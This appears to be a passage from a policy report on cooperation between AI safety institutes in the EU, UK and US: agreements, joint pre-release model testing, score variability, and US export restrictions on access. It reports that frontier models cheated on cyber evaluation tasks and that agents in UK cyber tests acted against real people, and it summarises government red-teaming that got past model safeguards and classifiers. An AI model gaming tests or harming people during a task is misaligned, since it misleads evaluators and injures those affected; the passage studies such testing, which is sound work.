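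She argued for being able to use the models. In her reported remarks, she did not request joint testing, a share in American test results or warning before the next order. Her focus on use was understandable in a week when Europeans had just lost access, but it would not have given the EU AI Office a counterpart in Washington.

The EU made more visible progress with Anthropic. Before the suspension, it had been negotiating access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, to Mythos, a model that can find and combine unknown security flaws in software. Commission and ENISA officials planned to meet the company again in San Francisco the day after the Evian speech. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. That is a long wait for a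 model that finds software flaws. It is unclear how much the appeal at Evian contributed to ENISA getting access.

Virkkunen also drew a less conciliatory lesson from the episode, that Europe must depend less on foreign technology. The Commission has since acted on both lessons. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported her call for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies, along with a promise to keep enforcing EU rules. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, von der Leyen saw a chance to raise worldwide AI rules with American legislators, according to Uuk, but she did not expect quick results. Congress could order or fund a channel to the EU AI Office, but President Trump's officials would have to run it because CAISI belongs to the executive branch.

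### The written arrangement with Singapore

In November 2024 the European Commission and Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information signed an administrative arrangement between the EU AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) describes its contents, and the table compares them with that year's dialogue with the United States.

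| Subject | US–EU dialogue, 2024 | EU–Singapore arrangement, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Scientific exchange on benchmarks and potential risks | Exchange of information and best practices on the safety of general-purpose models |
| Testing | No joint tests | Joint testing and evaluations |
| Tools and benchmarks | Benchmarks as a topic for exchange; shared interest in watermarking tools | Development of tools and benchmarks |
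| Standards | Support for the Council's joint roadmap | Standardisation activities |
| Research | Discussion of weather modelling; further exchange on synthetic content | Research on how to advance safe and trustworthy AI |
| Future trends | Exchange of information | Exchange of views |
| Wider framework | Trade and Technology Council, no longer active | EU–Singapore Digital Partnership, signed in 2023 |

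Joint testing is the largest difference from the American dialogue. It was an ambitious commitment in November 2024, when the EU AI Office had not yet tested a model by itself. Connected Automated Driving's summary names no models or timetable, so the commitment is looser than the American one to Britain, which was to carry out at least one test. Still, officials on both sides can cite the text when they ask for staff or money, whereas the American dialogue never gave them one to cite.

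Singapore was also an easier partner than the United States. It has no company like OpenAI or Anthropic that the EU might fine, and no dispute with the EU comparable to the American one over digital rules. The lack of such companies also means that Singapore can't secure access to unreleased American models any more than the EU can, so the arrangement does nothing about the Union's main difficulty. The two institutes can compare methods and test models that are already public.

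The wider framework has probably also helped. A Digital Partnership is a standing agreement on technology between the EU and one country, and Blablová and colleagues list others with Japan, South Korea and Canada. The EU has used a Trade and Technology Council with India since 2022, so the format can continue after the original EU-US council ends if both sides want to keep it.

### Four levels of engagement with Britain

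In a 2025 Oxford brief, Thurnherr and colleagues considered how closely the EU AI Office and UK AISI should work together. They found that both bodies evaluate general-purpose models and watch for new risks, but only the Office helps apply rules and investigates breaches. They proposed choosing one of four levels of engagement for each task.

*Collaboration* is the closest level, in which staff from both institutions work as one team on a common problem. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend it when little of the information is sensitive, when neither body could manage alone, or when the matter is urgent. Their examples include working together on European AI standards, preparing jointly for AI summits, jointly testing models already on the market, and rotating researchers between the two offices.

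In *coordination*, each body does its own work but adapts it to the other's. The two could agree on who evaluates which systems, measure results in the same way and meet periodically to interpret them. They could also specialise, with UK AISI perhaps leading on new evaluation methods and frontier capabilities while the EU AI Office works on standard evaluation frameworks and fitting them into regulation. British tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could then help companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a memorandum of understanding as a starting point.

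*Communication* means that each side shares what it knows without expecting the other to act differently. They think this suits risk monitoring and incident reports, because the two bodies may define an incident differently. A short guide to each side's terms could go with the reports to prevent misunderstandings.

*Separation* means deliberately working apart. They think it is right where information is secret or belongs to a company, where the drawbacks of joint work would outweigh its benefits, or where the two sides' priorities differ. Their main example is testing unreleased models for threats to national security. They also think each side should be free to choose its own relationship with Washington and set its own risk thresholds.

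Most tasks could be handled at any of the four levels. For incidents, Thurnherr and colleagues propose collaborating on a common registry, coordinating on shared definitions, communicating by exchanging reports, and separately monitoring highly sensitive cases such as cyberattacks on AI companies. The levels work best as a set of options, which is roughly how the brief presents them when it recommends deciding case by case.

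A harder problem is that a finding can be urgent, which favours collaboration, but also secret, which favours separation. In the power grid case, the testers have found a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model, and the finding is sensitive and partly the company's property. Thurnherr and colleagues give no rule for deciding which consideration should take priority. In practice secrecy probably would, since UK AISI needs the developer's goodwill for its next test and the EU AI Office can now fine that developer, so the two bodies would work most closely on subjects where mistakes matter least.

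There is still a reasonable case for closer links, because UK AISI has testing experience that the EU AI Office lacks, while the Office has legal powers that UK AISI does not. The Office must judge whether developers' own safety tests are any good, so UK AISI's testing methods would be useful to it even without findings about particular companies. Methods are also much easier to share than those findings, and UK AISI already publishes some of its tools.

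### What London and Brussels have agreed

The UK and the EU have not announced a memorandum between the two bodies. The first EU–UK summit since Brexit, on 19 May 2025, set up a general Strategic Partnership, and a second followed in Brussels on 20 November 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026). AI was not among the main results. *FAQ* (Edwicker, 2026), a guide from the campaign group Best for Britain, lists a youth experience scheme, a link between the two emissions trading systems and an agreement on food and plant health.

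UK and EU leaders agreed to launch a digital partnership in 2027. According to *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (Shepherd, 2026), it will cover cybersecurity, scientific research and "critical technologies", and could extend to AI safety, quantum computing and digital wallets. The two sides have yet to settle its structure and functions, and nobody has said whether the EU AI Office and UK AISI would handle any work on AI safety.

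The leaders also want to protect their "regulatory autonomy". For Britain this presumably means that cooperation will not oblige it to copy the EU AI Act, and for the EU that British views will not soften the Act's enforcement. The two sides could still readily exchange methods and incident reports. Accepting each other's evaluation results, one of the closest forms of collaboration in the Oxford brief, would be harder to reconcile with autonomy, because a regulator that accepts a foreign test gives up some control over its own decisions.

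Singapore's Digital Partnership with the EU dates from 2023, and the arrangement between the institutes dates from late 2024. At roughly the same pace, the EU AI Office and UK AISI might have their own arrangement in 2028, although nothing obvious stops them from signing one sooner.

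## How two governments test a model together

The British and American institutes have gone further with joint testing than any other pair. In late 2024 they tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a long technical report on each. Much more capable models now exist, but the reports are probably still the most detailed public account of how two governments test a model together.

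### From the developer's consent to the public report

A joint test requires the developer's consent, because neither institute can demand a model. Before the 2024 tests, the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST announced that the institute would work closely with its British partners on feedback to the companies. UK AISI has separate voluntary agreements with both companies. A company can therefore give one institute access and refuse the other. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might refuse the British institute.

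The developer then gives the institutes access for a limited period, though not always to the finished product. In their report on o1, US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) say they tested an early version without the full set of safeguards planned for release. This version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors.

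The Sonnet test covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 test left out safeguards. Both institutes tested in every area instead of dividing them up. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the tests as "separate but complementary".

The test sets were mostly separate too. The Americans relied on public benchmarks, which other researchers can rerun. The British used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private because a model may have seen public challenges and their answers in training. The main overlap was HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that both institutes used to test Sonnet's safeguards. The Americans also ran many of their tests on Inspect, the British toolkit. But that autumn, according to NIST, the two institutes and Singapore ran identical benchmarks on a public model in an exercise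 for the International Network.

Most of the tests treat the model as an agent. The testers' software sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model proposes a command. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual computer and returns the output. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. The testers first run the tests on a practice set, check the logs for faults in their own setup and fix them before the full run. With o1, some faults remained in the full run, so the testers went back to the practice set and then ran everything again.

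The institutes help each other interpret results but do not merge them, so each score in the two reports comes from one institute. Each side can also bring in specialists from its own government. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with cybersecurity, and health and homeland security experts helped with biology.

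Both developers received the initial findings before release, but the institutes published their reports afterwards. Anthropic released Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the report on it followed on 19 November. The o1 report came out 13 days after the model. The British institute withheld its biology results both times, and the Sonnet report refers to some of the successful attacks only by number.

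### The 2024 scores

The institutes compared each model with others already on the market. They tested Sonnet against its earlier version and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and for o1 they added the upgraded Sonnet. The table gives the main scores, with the best comparison model in brackets.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
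| Hacking tasks at non-expert level | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| 9 machine learning tasks | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

In the hacking tests, the model had to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a target system, and a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. The British graded difficulty by the experience a person would need, with apprentice level meaning one to three years in cybersecurity. The Americans graded it by the time the fastest human team had taken in competition, and no model solved a challenge that had taken its fastest team longer than 75 minutes. Scores on the machine learning tasks were set so that zero meant no improvement on a simple starting solution and 100 per cent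 matched the best human entry.

In biology, the Americans asked the models 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared their scores with those of PhD-level experts. Sonnet did worse than the experts on three of the five question sets, about as well on reading tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences. o1 did worse than the experts on four sets and about as well on reading tables.

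The safeguard results were the most worrying. Both institutes got Sonnet to comply with most of the harmful requests they tried, using techniques that were mostly public already. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) note that other companies' models had the same weakness, but stress that the results don't indicate whether a model is safe to release. The tests covered a narrow set of risks in a short time, and users would probably find better techniques than the testers did.

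The two institutes' cyber tests ranked o1 and Sonnet differently. In the American test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and Sonnet solved 14. In the British test, Sonnet did better at both levels of difficulty. Both results can be right, because three of the four challenges that o1 solved and Sonnet did not were cryptography problems that no other model solved, and the differences in the British test were within the margin of error. Someone who read only the American figures might have concluded that o1 was better at hacking in general.

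Many of the differences were also tiny. Sonnet's 36 per cent on the British apprentice tasks in November was five tasks out of 14, and the best comparison model's 29 per cent was four. A month later the British scored the same Sonnet at 46 per cent, or six out of 13, so one more success and one fewer task raised its score by ten points. The American hacking score for Sonnet rose by one challenge in the same month. Sonnet's score on the machine learning tasks fell from 57 per cent to 49 at most, even though the Americans had allowed more attempts and steps.

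The o1 report is also inconsistent about o1's apprentice score. Its opening summary of the British findings gives 46 per cent, but the detailed results and NIST's public summary give 36 per cent. No whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36 per cent. The true gap between o1 and Sonnet may again have been a single task.

### Why two institutes get different scores from one model

As the o1 results show, the choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. Scores can differ even on identical tasks.

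Prompts are one reason. The British told the model very little about each hacking task, to keep the tasks suitably hard. The Americans expanded the instructions for the machine learning tasks, so that the model would not waste steps working out what they wanted. An agent that suits one model may also work badly with another. The testers had tuned their agent for Sonnet in November, and warned that this could create arbitrary differences between Sonnet and the other models.

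The tools a model can use also affect its test results. Sonnet beat the experts on sequence questions only when it could run Python code. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute gave agents internet access, to match what an attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and resumed most testing around the start of October. Its scores from before and after that change may not be fully comparable, and a partner with different rules would add another difference in test conditions.

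The number of attempts often has a larger effect. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In an invented test of ten tasks, the model always solves two, solves each of four others on one attempt in five, and never solves the remaining four.

- An institute that allows one attempt will report an average of (2 + 4 × 0.2) ÷ 10, or 28 per cent.
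- An institute that allows ten attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, of seeing each of the four uncertain tasks solved. It will report (2 + 4 × 0.89) ÷ 10, or about 56 per cent.

Now suppose that one institute's automatic grader is strict and rejects a quarter of the correct answers because of their formatting.

| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader | 28% | 56% |
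| Strict grader | 21% | 52% |

The same model scores anywhere from 21 to 56 per cent without either institute making a mistake. Extra attempts also remove most of the strict grader's effect on the score, because the model has more chances to format an answer properly.

In the real tests, the gap between one attempt and ten was usually smaller. On an average attempt, o1 solved 34.5 per cent of the American challenges, and within ten attempts it solved 45 per cent, because it solved most challenges either nearly every time or not at all. The number of attempts mattered more in tests of safeguards. One British attack got Sonnet to comply with 78 per cent of a set of harmful requests on the first try and 98 per cent within five, so trying each request only once would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

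The limit on each attempt also affects the results. Halving the American limit from 100 messages to 50 would have lowered Sonnet's score by less than one point, but o1 kept solving challenges after the other models' scores had levelled off. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on computing power changes both an agent's measured capability and how fast frontier models seem to improve.

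Grading involves judgement even when a computer does it. In the Sonnet test, the British found some correct flags in the wrong format and counted them by hand. They did not check every software task this way, and they acknowledge that some good solutions may have failed because of formatting. Models can also get credit they have not earned. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a British study cheated on cyber tasks. A grader that looks only for the flag will count some of this cheating as success, though a person who reads the logs may catch it.

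### Agents and safeguards in 2025

In 2025 the institutes moved from short pre-release tests to months of work on the same companies' defences. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that CAISI completed its part in partnership with UK AISI, and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credits the collaboration. Most of the details come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

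The institutes seem to have worked largely in parallel at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's examination of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the system, and then attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that a skilled attacker could have exploited in some circumstances. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but its staff then combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

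UK AISI worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It tested successive prototypes from May 2025, with roughly weekly meetings, until after the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers its internal policies, access to the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and versions of its models without some of their guardrails. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its monitoring software or changing how it enforced its rules.

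With this access, the testers could see things that a real attacker could not, and OpenAI had switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. Testers find more flaws per week under these conditions, but the results give little indication of how often an outsider would find the same ones. According to OpenAI, the British testers judged by the end that the safeguards had become substantially stronger and that anyone developing a similar attack would probably trigger enough alerts to get their account banned.

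Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that each institute tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects attempts to get around a model's safeguards, before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that both continued testing afterwards. Anthropic fixed most of the weaknesses they found one by one, but one attack led it to redesign the system's architecture. The company credits only "government red-teamers", so outsiders can't tell which institute found which weakness, or whether either would have missed something the other caught.

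### A Chinese model in 2026

The best recent example of a joint test is the US and UK institutes' assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which would let anyone run it on their own computers. NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The institutes probably did not need special access, because the model was already on sale.

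They gave Kimi K3 41 tasks on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which the model must build a working attack from a known software flaw. It completed no full exploits, whereas leading American models completed 20, according to The Decoder. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models.

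The other main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Evaluators gave Kimi K3 initial access, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. A tester who tried only once would most likely have reported that the model could not complete the attack. Even a test with ten attempts would miss a model with a true success rate of one in ten about 35 per cent of the time.

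UK AISI had previously tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network, where the model succeeded in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Today. Kimi K3's one success and GPT-5.5's two are too few to rank the models, even if the testers used the same settings. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is much clearer on ExploitBench. The results on the network still show how far models have come since 2024, because a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack.

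The presentation of the results has also changed. The 2024 charts have error bars of one standard error, while the ExploitBench chart shows 95 per cent confidence intervals, which would be about twice as wide for the same data. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared under both institutes' names, whereas the earlier reports credited each score to one institute. The assessment was preliminary, and the AI Security Institute planned to run its usual cyber tests on the model once the weights were public.

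### What a second institute adds

Two institutes that tested a model separately and published their methods would provide much of the same evidence as a joint test. They would still have disagreed about o1, and a careful reader could have worked out why. Joint work helps most before the results exist, when staff can point out faults in each other's setups, and just afterwards, when they can discuss a surprising score before anyone acts on it. Outsiders can't easily see this benefit, but it matters when access to the model is brief and the test can't easily be repeated.

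Joint testing also gives each government access to skills and tests that it lacks. The Americans could call on the National Security Agency, and the British had private hacking tasks and, in 2025, a team with experience of biological safeguards. But the developer has to support two groups of testers, both of which know its model's weaknesses. Joint testing may not be worth this for a routine model.

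Agreement between the institutes is most persuasive when their methods differ. When they tested Sonnet's safeguards, they used different attacks and partly different requests, and both got through, so the finding is much less likely to be the result of one team's mistake. The 2024 cyber tests couldn't provide this check because the institutes shared no cyber tasks. If each institute ran a small common set of tasks with its own prompts, tools and graders, they could measure how much of a difference in their results comes from the testers. Their other tasks could stay separate to cover a wider range.

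### Whether the findings changed a release

Neither 2024 report describes any change to a model, delay or new release condition resulting from the institutes' findings. Anthropic released Sonnet after learning that both institutes could get past its safeguards. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, thought the results raised "alarming questions" about the state of AI safety. Anthropic could reply that Sonnet was no worse in this respect than models already on sale, and that the institutes had explicitly declined to judge whether it should be released. The institutes tested an unfinished version of OpenAI's o1 and did not test its safeguards.

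The 2025 work changed the products. Both companies describe particular repairs, some made before a release, and they would have little reason to invent flaws in their own systems. However, they have an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, and they chose which examples to publish. OpenAI concluded that continuing work can achieve more than a single test before release, which fits the evidence. Testers with one short window can only report a flaw, but a team that returns every week can also check whether the repair worked.

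The institutes published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. This was the last useful moment for a warning, because published weights are so hard to control. Moonshot still released them, since it had little reason to hesitate after the institutes found that its model trailed the American ones, and neither institute had any authority over it. OpenAI and Anthropic, in their accounts of the 2025 work, also haven't reported postponing or cancelling a release because of something the institutes found.

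## Who decides whether a foreign institute may see a model

To test an unreleased American model, UK AISI needs the developer to offer access, the US government to allow it and, in practice, American security officials to be willing to let a foreign team examine it. Before 2026, only the developer's consent seemed to matter, because the US government had not visibly obstructed a British test.

The public often can't tell whether a developer has consented. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on access, for commercial and security reasons. Ministers have since named models when they wanted to show that the institute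 was still getting access.

The US government can use law or persuasion to try to stop a company from sharing a model with a foreign institute. If the Commerce Department requires an export licence, a company that shares a model without one breaks the law. The White House can also ask a company not to share. The company may refuse, but it knows that an order could follow.

Security officials are involved because the US government wants to see powerful models first. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to submit such models for government testing for up to 30 days before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes this as an exclusive preview, ahead of any other "trusted partner". The threshold that determines which models are covered is classified, so a British tester waiting for a model may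 not know whether the American preview applies to it.

### The export order of June

UK AISI had early access to both models at the centre of the June dispute, and a British minister confirmed to the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had tested them in advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model for finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a general-use model of the same class with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that UK AISI, the US government, private organisations and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch.

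The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, three days after Fable's launch. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order applied to foreign governments as well as to companies and individuals, which would have covered UK AISI. The institute had finished its tests before the launch, but it could no longer retest the models to check whether Anthropic's repairs had worked.

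The legal argument behind the order could matter to foreign testers for much longer than the order did. The department treated remote access to a model as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it required a licence for every foreign person. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. If the department is right, it can license or refuse almost any test that UK AISI runs on an American company's servers.

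Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the answer was "zero chance". Belonging to Five Eyes and having UK AISI did not get Britain an exemption, although the New Statesman (2026) thought that month that they left it better placed than the EU to deal with American restrictions.

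On 26 June the department sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department had exempted named organisations, including their foreign staff, within two weeks, so it could have written a similar exemption for UK AISI.

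The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Teiss' *Anthropic reversal signals AI security balancing act* reports that Anthropic had agreed to add safeguards and work more closely with the government. Lifting the order did not automatically restore access to Mythos 5, the stronger model, because Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over which foreign partners could have it.

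### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received the model for testing. According to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic gave no reason, but it said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

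The same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. When reporters asked about Mythos, the Cabinet Office pointed to that test and said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. The two companies may have made different choices, or officials may have been more worried about Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards than an ordinary commercial model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested watching whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached the institute before release. If it did, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception.

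Anthropic next released Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the United States had tested them. Kelly understood the request to include those three models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, is one of two White House officials reportedly due to oversee senior staff at CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, so his office may now have a say over both CAISI and UK AISI's access to models.

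On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The newspaper said that Narayan had lobbied for the change behind the scenes, and that the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (cited in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

The restriction probably lasted longer than the 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. If the White House had already made its request when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, British testers were shut out of at least some models for about six weeks. Butcher attributes the withholding to the White House, but nobody has published the date of the request, and Anthropic may have withheld the model on its own initiative or under a separate understanding.

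Governments and companies have confirmed some of these events on the record, while the evidence for others comes from anonymous officials.

| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release | Official: a minister in the House of Lords, and Anthropic |
| The June order | Anthropic's statement; the US government did not publish its letter, but Reuters obtained a copy |
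| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | A Financial Times report; UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access |
| The September request | Politico's report, which an unnamed British official confirmed to Bloomberg on 25 September |
| Washington's reason for it | An unnamed senior US official, speaking to Politico |
| The October reversal | The Telegraph's report; the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters |

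The evidence for the request is fairly strong, since officials on both sides described it. There is weaker public evidence for the reversal, but British officials would have had good reason to correct the report if they were still waiting for models.

### Washington's case for going first

The unnamed American official said that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. There is a serious argument for this order. If a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs American banks and power stations, anyone who can use the model can find those flaws too until the owners repair them. Each additional group with access also increases the risk that the model or its findings will leak. The US government is responsible for protecting those systems and has jurisdiction over the company. A short delay does an ally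 little harm, and the ally benefits from many of the repairs because it uses the same software.

The danger is plausible. OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability as "critical", according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). A cautious American official could also object that testing itself carries risks, since agents in UK AISI's cyber tests acted against real people, but no official seems to have given that reason.

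The official also said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The policy can't have been very old or very strict, because both governments worked on Fable 5 in the weeks before its June launch, and UK AISI tested Astra before its release in September. Perhaps American testers had always got access first, and the White House now wanted a longer gap before foreign testers did.

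Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, offers a less friendly explanation. In his view, Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. That description fits the EU AI Office better than UK AISI. An American lawyer instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, but UK AISI has no role in that regulation.

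The argument for securing American systems first justifies a head start for American agencies, but not keeping British testers out until release. If the agencies use all 30 days of their preview and the company launches the next day, a British team that has to wait for them to finish gets no time, but if they finish in ten days, the British team could have the other 20. The September request was hardest to defend for the three models that were on sale when Politico reported it, because the public, including foreign governments, could already use them.

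### The British case for early access

Early access gives a government time to prepare before a model's public release, when attackers can also start using it. In April 2026 UK AISI tested a preview of Mythos, which was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step network attack and did so in three of ten attempts. On 15 April ministers warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. They drew on the institute's finding that Mythos was much better at cyber offence than any earlier model. The National Cyber Security Centre also worked with the institute on advice for companies.

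A second team may also find what the first one misses. Miles Brundage, who used to research policy at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Leaving out the institute with more capacity makes little sense if the aim is to find dangerous flaws quickly. Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a cross-border crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakens the evidence governments would need to deal with one.

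The June dispute shows the limits of this argument. The order followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, even though UK AISI and others had tested those safeguards at length. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that the flaws it exposed were minor, and that other public models could find them too. One peer said in the Lords that UK AISI had also found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this. Early access let British testers warn the company and the British government, but it did not let them stop a launch.

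Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, excluding a British government team removes one of the smaller risks of a leak. The British case for some access before release seems stronger than the American case against it, but Britain's case against a brief American head start is much weaker.

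### A legal power to compel access

Some people want companies to have a duty to cooperate, rather than relying on their goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, says that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". In the June debate, a peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models in Britain. The minister replied that sector regulators are best placed to judge the risks in their own fields, which barely addressed the risks of models that had not yet been released.

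A law would work best against a developer that is reluctant to share a model but wants British customers. Parliament could, for example, forbid the sale of a frontier model in Britain until UK AISI had tested it. This would not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering that model to British customers. It also could not have overcome the June order, because a company that could not get the required American export licence would have to keep its model out of Britain. British users would then lose the model, and British testers would still have no access to it.

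The law could be more useful against an informal request like the one in September. OpenAI or Anthropic could have told the White House that they had a legal duty to share their models with UK AISI, whereas under a voluntary arrangement they had only a preference. RUSI similarly argues that common standards of access would give companies more political weight to resist government pressure.

Companies might be less open with UK AISI if it could block the sale of their models. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company that feared a ban might hand over only what the law required, and UK AISI could lose the kind of access that OpenAI gave it in 2025. Britain could reduce this risk by giving UK AISI the power to demand access and leaving any power to block a sale to another body, though companies would still expect the two to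 share information.

The proposals before Parliament do not settle this question. Ministers' amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could eventually allow inspections of foreign AI companies, but it was not yet law. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel took up in September, would create powers to monitor and control AI. But it aims to prevent the development of superintelligence within the United Kingdom, and would not oblige a company in California to show anyone its next model.

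### Working without early access

Another response is to depend less on unreleased models. McBride thinks any British strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more hopeful. They want the institute to help build a British industry of private AI testers, and to do research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

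UK AISI can do much of this without asking Washington, and it can also test openly distributed models such as Kimi K3. But even after a closed commercial model is released, an ordinary customer does not get the unguarded versions and internal information that a developer can give testers. The June order also cut off access to a model that was already on sale. This work is a sensible fallback, but the British government can't use it to learn what is coming next from the American laboratories.

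In June the British government was investing £1.6 billion in the country's AI capabilities, including £1.1 billion for hardware, and some members of the House of Lords wanted it to pay for a national model as well. A British model might protect British users if Washington cut them off again, but UK AISI would still have no way of knowing what Anthropic's or OpenAI's next model could do.

### What Britain could offer in return

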